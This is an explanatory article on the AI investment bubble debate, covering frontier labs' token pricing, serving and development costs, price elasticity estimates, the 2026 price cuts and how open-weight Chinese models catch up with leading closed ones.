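# The AI investment bubble debate and whether cheap models erode the value of frontier labs

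## What the dispute is about

In the AI bubble debate, investors, economists and technology analysts disagree about whether AI companies, and the chips and data centres behind them, cost more than their future earnings can justify. Much of the debate concerns frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability available. By July 2026 investors valued Anthropic and OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion each, according to a Vox article that ChinaTechNews republished as *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026). In the two months before the article appeared, three Chinese companies released cheaper models that came close to the best American ones. Anyone who buys a share in a frontier lab is betting that it can earn very large profits despite such competition.

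### How a frontier lab earns and spends

A lab's product is a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what should come next. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Most frontier labs sell closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or a licensed reseller. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and usually modify them. The industry measures use of both kinds in tokens, units of text that are each about three quarters of an English word.

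The simplest way for a lab to charge is by the token. A software company connects its program to the lab's computers through an API (application programming interface) and pays for the tokens it sends and receives. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, lists prices from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), cost $1.40 and $4.40. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would therefore cost 20 cents on Fable 5 and just over 2 cents on GLM-5.2. Token prices can be misleading because some models use far more tokens than others to reach an answer, so Taboga also reports the cost of running each model through one standard set of tests, which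 was $5,631 for Fable 5 and $712 for GLM-5.2.

Per-token sales are Anthropic's largest source of revenue, according to the investment site InterCapital. The company also signs fixed-rate contracts that reserve capacity for large customers and sells consumer subscriptions that start at $20 a month. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Microsoft's chief executive described a subscription as an entitlement to a certain amount of consumption. The customer gets a predictable bill, and the seller carries the risk that some subscribers will use the service heavily. Many subscriptions now pay for coding agents, in which a harness (software that manages the model's context, tools and repeated calls) lets the model work through a programming task. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, passed an annualised revenue run rate (revenue from a short recent period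 scaled up to a year) of $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

Labs also sell through cloud companies. The research firm Sacra notes, for instance, that developers can reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI has turned to advertising because only 5% of ChatGPT's users pay. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans sees the advertising partly as a way to cover the cost of serving those who don't pay, and partly as a way to give them better, more expensive models in the hope that they will come back more often.

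Every answer from an AI lab's model uses chips and electricity, whereas internet companies of the 2010s such as Facebook spent almost nothing to add another profile. Training the model is also expensive. According to Vox's article, the initial run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and several months of post-training follow, in which hired physicians, mathematicians and programmers grade the model's answers and the model goes through millions of rounds of trial and error. Research staff are expensive too. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and took part in the Nadella interview, put Meta's spending on AI talent at more than $20 billion.

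### The profit equation

All of this fits into one line:

**profit = (price − serving cost) × volume − cost of developing models**

Price here means average revenue per unit of use, such as a million tokens, whether the revenue comes from metered billing, subscriptions or advertising. Serving cost is the cost of inference for the same unit. Development cost covers training runs, experiments and the researchers who conduct them, and it does not depend on the number of customers.

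A hypothetical example shows how price, volume and costs interact. Suppose a lab sells 10 billion units of a million tokens each in a year, at $5 a unit, and spends $2 a unit on serving them. That leaves $30 billion, or $10 billion in profit after spending $20 billion on developing models. If a rival forces the price down by a fifth, to $4, the serving margin (revenue minus inference cost, as a share of revenue) falls only from 60% to 50%, but the profit disappears. It returns to $10 billion if volume rises by half or serving cost falls to $1 a unit. A modest price cut can therefore wipe out a lab's profit, but investors can't judge its effect without knowing how volume and serving costs change.

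The equation treats serving as a cost that rises and falls with use, but labs contract for computing capacity years ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. To the extent that a lab must pay for chips whether or not customers use them, serving is effectively a fixed cost, and losing volume hurts the lab more than the equation implies.

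Most arguments in the debate target a single term, such as price or volume. The argument about price is that open-weight models limit what anyone can charge. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, at $25, and adds that switching providers only takes a configuration change. On volume, an investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic.

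High development costs burden a lab but also keep rivals out, unless those rivals find a cheaper way to develop models. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model alarmed markets in January 2025, said that training its base model cost $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Taboga cautions that the DeepSeek figure leaves out earlier research and that later analyses raised doubts about the company's cost claims. Better chips and software lower the cost of serving models for the labs, but also for their competitors.

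### From cheap models to lower valuations

The case against the labs is that cheap access to capable models brings in more suppliers and substitutes, which pushes prices down, cuts margins and makes the labs worth less. Each of these steps is plausible, but none follows automatically. Economists would call the middle steps commoditisation, the process by which buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable, so that price falls towards cost.

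Cheap access may not produce many real suppliers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released its near-frontier model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and had to pause new subscriptions within days because demand exceeded its capacity. The number of suppliers may also shrink. Evans compares AI with airliners and semiconductors, where each generation costs more to develop than the last. Dozens of competitors have dwindled to Boeing and Airbus in airliners and to TSMC in cutting-edge semiconductors. He does not think this settles the matter in the labs' favour, because a few survivors could still sell at thin margins, especially if some use their models mainly to support other businesses.

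New suppliers may choose not to undercut existing ones. Vox called that summer's three Chinese models radically less expensive than American ones, which describes GLM-5.2 well but Kimi K3 rather badly. Moonshot charged $3 for input and $15 for output on K3. Running the standard set of tests on K3 cost 35% less than on Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% less than on Fable 5, but more than three times as much as on GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared.

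Even if prices fall, margins can hold if serving costs fall at the same pace. Dylan Patel made a similar argument to Nadella, saying that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from well below 40% to above 60% over 2025, a year with more Chinese open models than ever. This is a serious problem for the view that cheap models automatically erode frontier labs' margins, but the figures cover only one company and a period before Kimi K3.

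The last point in dispute is whether growth in use can make up for lower prices. Nadella recalled that Microsoft once feared the move from customers' own servers to the cloud would make it less profitable, but then found that the market expanded enormously. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, sees the same effect in AI, where a price war may hurt margins but is raising demand. Taboga estimates that on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models, weekly use of closed models from the four leading American labs rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, while their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. Token counts don't measure revenue, so a lab that sells forty times as many tokens at a much lower price may or may not be better off.

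### Who has argued what

The argument is older than the Chinese models. In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer whom Fortune (2023) identified as the author, circulated an internal document headed "We have no moat", meaning no lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from rivals. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it. Sernau had watched hobbyists improve LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked, by training a small add-on for about $100 instead of retraining the whole model. He concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones of comparable quality existed.

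Three years later, a great many people do pay. Sernau's hobbyists also depended on a base model that a very large company had paid to train. The open-weight models released in 2026 likewise come from companies that run expensive training, and those companies could stop publishing them.

Evans took a narrower view, writing in *The Deep Research problem* in February 2025 that the labs had "no moat or defensibility except access to capital". *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he told a London conference that May that their models were becoming commodities. The need for capital keeps out organisations that cannot raise it, but it does not distinguish the half-dozen that can from one another.

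Nadella warned in late 2025 that a model company may do all the hard work and find that "it's one copy away from that being commoditized", because a firm with its own data and a good harness can take an open model and train it further. He added that the argument could be made both ways, and that a single model far ahead of all others would take the whole market. Microsoft sells harnesses and cloud capacity, so it would benefit if models became commodities.

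A July 2026 Vox article describes the risk for investors. The enormous cost of reaching the frontier was supposed to protect the labs, but if Chinese companies can follow at much lower cost, frontier AI may be a low-margin business, however useful it is. Taboga counters that customers buy a complete service and that the model weights are only one input to it. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, also expects the frontier labs to be fine.

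### What would make it a bubble

In ordinary talk a bubble is a price that has gone up very fast. The stricter meaning is a price above what future profits can justify. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write it as P = F + B, where P is the market price, F the fundamental value and B whatever is left over. Fundamental value is the sum of expected future profits, each marked down for delay and risk:

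F = profit in year 1 / (1 + r) + profit in year 2 / (1 + r)² + …

Here r is the yearly return investors require for bearing the risk. Wang and Chen use free cash flow, the cash left after investment, instead of profit. The leftover B can persist for years if buyers expect to resell at a higher price.

Nobody can observe F, so it has to be estimated. For a frontier lab, that means forecasting price, serving cost, volume and development cost over many years. Two people who agree on every published figure can therefore disagree about whether there is a bubble. A gap between the market price and an estimate of F may exist only because the estimate left something out. A later crash would not settle the dispute, because an investment can be sensible when it is made and still lose money.

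Wang and Chen recommend judging each layer of the industry separately, which is good advice because people who say "AI is a bubble" may mean that the labs are overvalued, that companies have built too many chips and data centres, or that AI is of little use. One of these claims can be true while another is false. If the labs lose customers to open-weight models, somebody still has to run those models. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) points out that the most capable version of K3 needs a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars, so K3's success is fairly good for Nvidia. A glut of data centres would hurt their owners but lower serving costs for any lab that rents at the market price.

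Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% over the days Taboga examined in January 2025, when investors reacted to DeepSeek's claims of cheap training. After the release of Kimi K3, they fell 4.6%, while shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga interprets the DeepSeek episode as news about how many chips AI would need and the Kimi episode as news about one more credible supplier. He warns that these are raw price changes. Both episodes came during an earnings season, and the second overlapped with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

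The complaint that AI is of little use is separate from the argument that cheap models erode the labs' value, and the two are hard to reconcile. Cheap models threaten the labs only because customers want what the models do. If competition drives prices down to cost, most of the benefit goes to those customers, and investors in the labs can lose heavily even though the technology works. Wang and Chen recall that something similar happened with the internet. Search and online shopping became central to the economy, but many internet companies of the late 1990s were still worth far less than their shareholders had paid.

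## How fast prices fall and what that does to total spending

Both sides of the debate accept that AI is getting cheaper, but they may have different prices in mind. One is the posted price of the best model, which is what a lab charges per million tokens for its strongest model. This price has not fallen steadily. Another is the price of a fixed level of capability, such as what a customer must pay today for a model as good as the best one a year ago. This price has been falling by about 70% a year. A third is the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses, so a customer who switches to a model with a lower token price can end up with a higher bill.

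### A fixed level of capability

The most detailed estimate comes from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They matched weekly use of models on OpenRouter, from February 2024 to October 2026, with posted prices and with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that puts all widely available models through the same tests. To separate changes in price from changes in quality they ran a hedonic regression, which explains a product's price by its features:

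log price = week effect + a × log capability + b × log speed + c × log context window + adjustments for reasoning models and open weights

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Since the regression accounts for these features, the week effect tracks the price of a model whose measured features stay the same. That price falls by 71% a year, so capability that sold for $10 per million tokens would sell for $2.90 after one year and 84 cents after two.

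Labs rarely do this by cutting the price of a model already on sale. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a matched-model index, which excludes new arrivals by comparing only the model versions on sale in two consecutive weeks. A version is one fixed set of weights sold under one name. If every version counts equally, the index falls by 14% a year. If heavily used versions count for more, it rises by about 11%, because Google and DeepSeek each raised the promotional launch price of a popular model once customers had adopted it. Nearly all of the 71% therefore comes from new models that offer more for the money. When a rival overtakes its model, a lab usually leaves the price alone and loses sales, which lowers volume in the profit equation.

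The average price customers paid per token fell by only 17% a year. They could have kept last year's capability at a steep discount, but most seem to have kept moving to better models. That is fairly good news for the labs, since customers who trade up don't necessarily spend less.

The 71% figure probably describes some customers better than others. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can change models by editing one line of code, and the data leave out the contracts that large companies negotiate. The index may also exaggerate the fall if labs tune their models to do well on standard tests, because scores could then rise faster than usefulness.

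### The best model on sale

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, follows posted input prices without holding quality fixed. Du sorted 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 into tiers and fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt), with a half-life of ln 2 / λ

Prices for economy models, which cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, halve every 1.10 years, a fall of 47% a year. Prices for mid-priced models halve every 1.55 years, a fall of 36% a year. Du compares both with Moore's Law, under which the price of computing would halve about every two years. The curve for flagship models, which cost more than $5, explains only 3% of the variation in their prices, too little to justify quoting a rate of decline.

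Du's rates are slower than the 71% estimate partly because the models within each tier kept improving while their prices fell. The tiers are also hard to interpret because Du defined them partly by price, so a flagship that becomes cheap enough stops counting as one. Even in the two cheaper tiers, the curves explain only 19% and 31% of the variation. A sequence of OpenAI models that Du lists is easier to interpret. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, $10 for GPT-4 Turbo that November, $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. That is a fall of about 73% a year, close to the hedonic estimate.

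Du argues that flagship prices have stayed high because of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1. DeepSeek launched R1 a few weeks later at $0.55. Du concludes that o1's price was due to market power, because nobody could sell reasoning so cheaply if it were inherently expensive. This conclusion holds only if DeepSeek was covering its costs and OpenAI could have served o1 as efficiently.

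OpenAI's top price rose in 2026, during what journalists were calling a price war. Its July flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the next flagship, released in September, at $10 and $50, the same as Claude Fable 5. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists its successor, released on 17 November, at $8 and $40, which is a fifth lower but still above the July price. A lab can charge like this only while its newest model is clearly better than last year's, so it has to keep paying for development.

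Even a single model has a range of posted prices. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges half the standard rate for batches of work that can wait, twice the standard rate for a fast mode and three times for an "ultrafast" mode, so a million output tokens cost anywhere from $20 to $120. Very long requests cost extra.

### What a finished task costs

The table gives Taboga's full comparison from July 2026. The test suite is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which covers reasoning, coding and general knowledge. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

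| Model | Input price | Output price | Output tokens per second | Cost of full test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 73.4 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 57.6 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | 68.7 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 32.9 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | 176.8 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | 52.0 | $640 |

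Kimi K3 cost 50% less than GPT-5.6 Sol based on output tokens, but only 29% less for the whole suite. Its discounts against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were also smaller for the whole suite.

The discounts shrink because K3 produced about 130 million output tokens over the suite, about twice the median of 63 million for other models. At $15 per million, K3's output cost $1,950, or 80% of its bill. With the median number of output tokens, its bill would have been about $1,430, 58% less than Sol's. Fable 5 produced at most 113 million output tokens, because at $50 per million that many would account for its entire bill. K3 also generates tokens more slowly than Fable 5, so it would have needed at least two and a half times as long to write its answers one after another.

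A model with higher token prices can even cost less to run. Grok 4.5 has higher input and output prices than GLM-5.2, yet it cost about 10% less to run on the suite. Opus 4.8 has the same input price as GPT-5.6 Sol and a lower output price, but it cost 9% more.

A change in how a model counts tokens can have a similar effect. Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5 has a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it produces about 30% more tokens from the same text than Sonnet 4.6's did. Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a customer who sent Sonnet 5 the same documents would have paid about 30% more for input.

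Running a test suite is still only a stand-in for a customer's work, because customers pay for failures too. If a customer can spot every failure and simply tries again, the expected cost of a success is

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success, while one that costs $1.60 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs $1.78. The more reliable model's advantage grows if a person has to check the results.

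Labs increasingly advertise cost per task, and they choose which tasks to report. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beats Fable 5 on a coding-agent index at less than half the cost. On the broader suite in Taboga's comparison, Sol cost 61% as much as Fable 5. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna, the smallest model in the same family, outperformed Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. OpenAI also reports that Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of their cost per task. That would be a fall of about 94% in a year, much steeper than the hedonic estimate, but it compares one very cheap model with some of the most expensive models of the previous year.

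Cost per task can also fall faster than the token price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so the cost of such a task should have dropped by more than the 20% cut in Astra's rates.

### The price cuts of 2026

On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 and $6 per million input and output tokens to $0.20 and $1.20, and the price of Terra, its middle model, by 20%, to $2 and $12. Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5 from an introductory $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 at the end of August, but made the lower price permanent on 10 August, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*. Sonnet 5's posted rates are now a third lower than Sonnet 4.6's, but its new tokenizer produces more tokens from the same text, so the actual saving is 13%. The planned increase would have made Sonnet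 5 about 30% more expensive than Sonnet 4.6 for the same text.

OpenAI then lowered GPT-5.6 Sol to $4 and $20 for three months. VeitB (2026) announced the temporary offer in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, posted on the company's developer forum on 21 August. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson described these prices as permanent. In less than three months, the price of OpenAI's smallest current model had fallen by 90% for input and more than 90% for output. Sol's price also fell steeply, but Sol was no longer the flagship.

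OpenAI attributes the July cuts to cheaper serving. GPT-5.6 Sol, working under human direction, rewrote some of the low-level software that runs on the chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. If both savings applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, they would reduce its serving cost by about 30%, far less than the 80% cut in its price. With those savings alone, Luna's new price would cover its serving cost only if its serving margin had been at least 71% before the cut. OpenAI may have made other savings it did not quantify, or accepted a thinner margin.

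Competition very likely played a part. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch, whereas OpenAI waited only three weeks. It also mentions growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, ties both OpenAI's cuts and Anthropic's decision to that pressure. Kimi K3, released two weeks before the July cuts, is an unlikely cause because its output price was two and a half times Luna's before the cut. GLM-5.2 is more plausible, since its output price was $4.40 against Luna's original $6.

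American labs were also pushing one another to lower prices. Once OpenAI cut Terra to $2 and $12, Sonnet 5 at $3 and $15 would have looked expensive whatever the Chinese labs were doing. In September xAI released Grok 4.7 and promoted it on price, but Mills noted that competitors' new releases wiped out much of its advantage within 24 hours.

This table gives list prices from late 2026, in dollars per million tokens. Most come from Franzen's comparison of 22 September. The prices for Opus 5.5 are inferred from his remark that GPT-6 Sol costs half as much.

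| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Grok 4.7 (shorter requests) | xAI | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 31 December) | Google | $0.75 | $3.75 |
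| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (off-peak) | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The cheapest model in the table is American. OpenAI now sells Luna for less than DeepSeek's off-peak rate and Astra for 80 times as much, so the contest is not simply between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, as people often picture it. A lab with such a range competes partly with itself, because customers who find Luna good enough stop paying for Astra.

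Several other prices fit the finding that improvement comes through new versions. Zhipu AI charges the same for GLM-5.3 as it did for GLM-5.2, and Grok 4.7 costs the same as Grok 4.5. But Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, and DeepSeek already charges double at peak hours.

### How revenue responds to a lower price

Whether a price cut costs a lab money depends on how much more its customers use. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Revenue is price times quantity, so for small changes

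percentage change in revenue ≈ (1 − ε) × percentage change in price

A price cut reduces revenue if ε, the price elasticity of demand, is below 1 and increases it if ε is above 1. If ε is exactly 1, revenue stays the same and customers get more for their money.

The approximation breaks down for cuts as large as those of 2026. If elasticity stays constant along the way, revenue is proportional to P^(1 − ε). Suppose the price halves. With an elasticity of 0.06, use rises by 4% and revenue is multiplied by 0.5^0.94, or 0.52, a fall of about 48%. With an elasticity of 1.5, use rises to 2.8 times its old level and revenue is multiplied by 0.5^(−0.5), or 1.41, a rise of about 41%. (The small-change formula would have predicted only 25%.)

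A price cut that raises revenue can still lower profit, because the lab must pay to serve the extra tokens. The hypothetical lab introduced with the profit equation sold 10 billion units at $5 each and spent $2 a unit on serving them, which left $30 billion to pay for development. If it halves its price and elasticity is 1.5, it sells 28.3 billion units and its revenue rises from $50 billion to $70.7 billion. Serving them at $2 each costs $56.6 billion, so only $14.1 billion is left. To get back to $30 billion, the lab must reduce its serving cost to $1.44 a unit. If elasticity is 0.06, the same price cut reduces revenue to $26 billion, so the lab could not get back to $30 billion even if serving cost nothing.

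The estimate of 0.06 for the price elasticity of demand is easy to misread. It comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that plotted the average cost of each model on OpenRouter's marketplace against its total use. The line through the points is almost flat, so a model that costs 10% less gets only about 0.5–0.7% more use. The study describes demand as relatively price-inelastic.

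Each point on that chart is a different model, and expensive models tend to be better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about five times as much per token as DeepSeek's V3 0324 but attracted roughly twice the use. Some models that cost five cents per million tokens got very little use because they were weak. Better models attract more use despite their higher prices, which hides most of the effect of price. Aubakirova and colleagues do not claim to have measured cause and effect.

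Zhang and colleagues compared models while holding capability, speed and other features fixed, and found an elasticity of about 0.7, more than ten times as high. This may still be too low if expensive models have advantages that tests don't capture. When they studied cases where a lab changed the price of one of its own models, they got 0.87, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 1.49. They also worked backwards from the labs' profit margins and got between 1.4 and 1.9. This calculation assumes that labs set prices to maximise profit, which rules out an elasticity below 1, since a lab facing one could earn more by raising its price and serving fewer tokens. But a lab that wants to win customers early might deliberately charge less.

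The range from 0.7 to about 2 includes values on both sides of the critical value of 1. The estimates also concern a single model whose price changes while its rivals' prices stay the same, so part of the extra use comes from those rivals. When everyone cuts prices at once, as roughly happened in the summer of 2026, there are no rivals' customers to win, and revenue grows only if people find new uses for AI. Each lab can therefore have good reason to cut its price even if the labs as a group lose revenue. The investors' question depends on how the whole market responds, which neither the chart nor the regressions measure.

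### Does cheaper AI raise total spending?

The labs and their backers expect people to find new uses for AI as prices fall. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) says, "When the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing". Mills cites a report by Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which found that falling token costs were increasing use and that overall spending on AI was rising.

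Use has grown rapidly. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026, and Zhang and colleagues put it at 164 trillion by October. Zhang and colleagues also found that OpenRouter's traffic had grown no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing across all its products, which suggests that the increase wasn't just a result of OpenRouter becoming more popular.

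Still, falling prices can't explain most of that growth. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the number of tokens on OpenRouter grew about 35-fold a year, while the average price paid fell by 17% a year. If price were the only cause, the price elasticity of demand would be about 19, which is implausibly high. Models also gained abilities that nobody could previously buy at any price. Coding agents read and write far more text per request than chatbots do, so some of the extra tokens represent longer work on the same task.

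Optimists often invoke the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount consumed. The resource here is computing power, so the paradox requires total demand for chips to rise even though each token needs less computing. Rising token counts alone don't demonstrate this, because customers buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper. As evidence, Taboga cites Nvidia's revenue, which grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, despite DeepSeek and its many successors.

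Nvidia's sales show that cheap models had not reduced demand for chips by then. But its largest customers buy for the demand they expect in later years, so its revenue would rise the same way in a bubble and is not evidence that the people who use AI are paying enough to justify those chips.

Money that customers have already paid is better evidence. The revenue figures that Zhang and colleagues use imply that OpenAI's total revenue was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about four and a half times. Spending on the leading labs rose steeply while the price of a given level of capability fell sharply, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheaper AI must mean a smaller market. It is much harder to tell whether lower prices or better models caused the increase. If better models caused most of it, revenue growth could stall when progress slows, even if prices keep falling.

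Company budgets limit this growth. A firm that has capped its AI spending behaves as if its elasticity were exactly 1. When prices halve, it buys twice as many tokens and the labs earn nothing extra. Subscriptions also cap spending. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, it left its subscription fees unchanged and let each request use less of a subscriber's allowance, so subscribers got more AI for the same money.

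Some signs suggest that companies watch what they spend on AI. Mills wrote in September that "AI sticker shock" felt like a distant memory after the summer's price cuts, which implies that buyers had felt it not long before. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Ramp, a corporate card company, based on billing data from 70,000 businesses. In July 2026, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of what these businesses spent on Anthropic's models and Fable 5 for 8%. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token, so they probably bought about seven times as many tokens from Opus 4.8. Willison takes this as support for the idea that Fable 5's price had limited its use.

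This is thin evidence for widespread caps, and the labs' revenue growth shows that many customers have been raising their budgets quickly. But even growing budgets can limit the labs' revenue. If prices halve in a year and companies raise their AI budgets by a quarter, they will buy two and a half times as many tokens, but the labs' revenue will rise by only 25%.

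## How followers catch up with the leading models

A frontier lab can charge a premium for its best model only until another company sells or gives away one that is about as good. In 2026 the makers of open-weight models needed roughly three to six months to match the best closed model on broad sets of tests, and longer on some kinds of difficult work. They did this with far less money than OpenAI or Anthropic had raised.

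### Why it costs less to follow

The company that goes first pays for the ideas that don't work. Later companies can avoid many of these failures, because a product on sale shows that an approach works even if its maker keeps the details secret. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay on the model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, suggests that this is much of the reason Chinese labs spend less. American labs put a lot of effort into big advances, while Chinese labs concentrate on catching up.

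Much research is public. K3's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it, belongs to a family of designs that researchers introduced in late 2024, with universities doing much of the work. Moonshot estimates that its design changes, together with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2, which means K3 needed roughly 40% as much computing to reach the same performance.

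Savings like these accumulate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. DeepSeek used about 4.0 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth as many, for the May 2025 version of R1. Yet that version scores 142 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, while GPT-4 scores 126. The difference is about twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

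DeepSeek's own cost figures are better known, and people often misread them. Besides the $5.576 million for training its base model, there is a figure of about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement-learning stage, from a later paper. In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Neither figure is the cost of developing R1, which would be

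**cost of a new model = final training run + experiments and failed runs + data + staff**

DeepSeek's figures cover only the computing for the final training run. Taboga notes that they leave out, among other things, ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz blames part of the January 2025 panic on people who compared the cost of this one run with the entire budgets of American labs.

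Estimates of other companies' training runs make a fairer comparison. Stanford's AI Index estimated the computing cost at $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These estimates are 14 to 34 times DeepSeek's figure. If Epoch's estimates are right, DeepSeek needed about a fifth as many operations as GPT-4, so each operation must have cost a little over a third as much. Newer chips and more efficient use of them could plausibly explain that lower cost per operation. DeepSeek's costs are mostly self-reported and have been doubted, but even if the run cost three times as much, it would still have cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4's.

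Staying near the frontier costs more than $5.6 million, because a company has to pay for all four terms every year. Interconnects reports that Chinese labs have raised orders of magnitude less capital than their American rivals, but could devote a larger share of their chips to training because they had few customers to serve until recently. They may also have had more chips than they were allowed, since Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

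Followers can also improve a model without repeating the long initial training run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October 2026 model as K3 with substantially more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu AI said that all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training and that the base model was unchanged.

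### How far behind open-weight models are

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, making it the largest open-weight model so far. It contains 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts, but uses only 16 at a time, so perhaps 50 billion parameters are active for each token. At its release it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, tying it for third with Claude Opus 4.8, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

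Estimates of how far K3 lagged behind the leading models varied. Interconnects estimated that it had narrowed the gap from a disputed six to nine months to about three to five. Mowshowitz put the gap at four months at least, and most likely six, with the base model further behind than the post-training. A preliminary result on Epoch's index also suggested six months, matching the existing trend for Chinese models.

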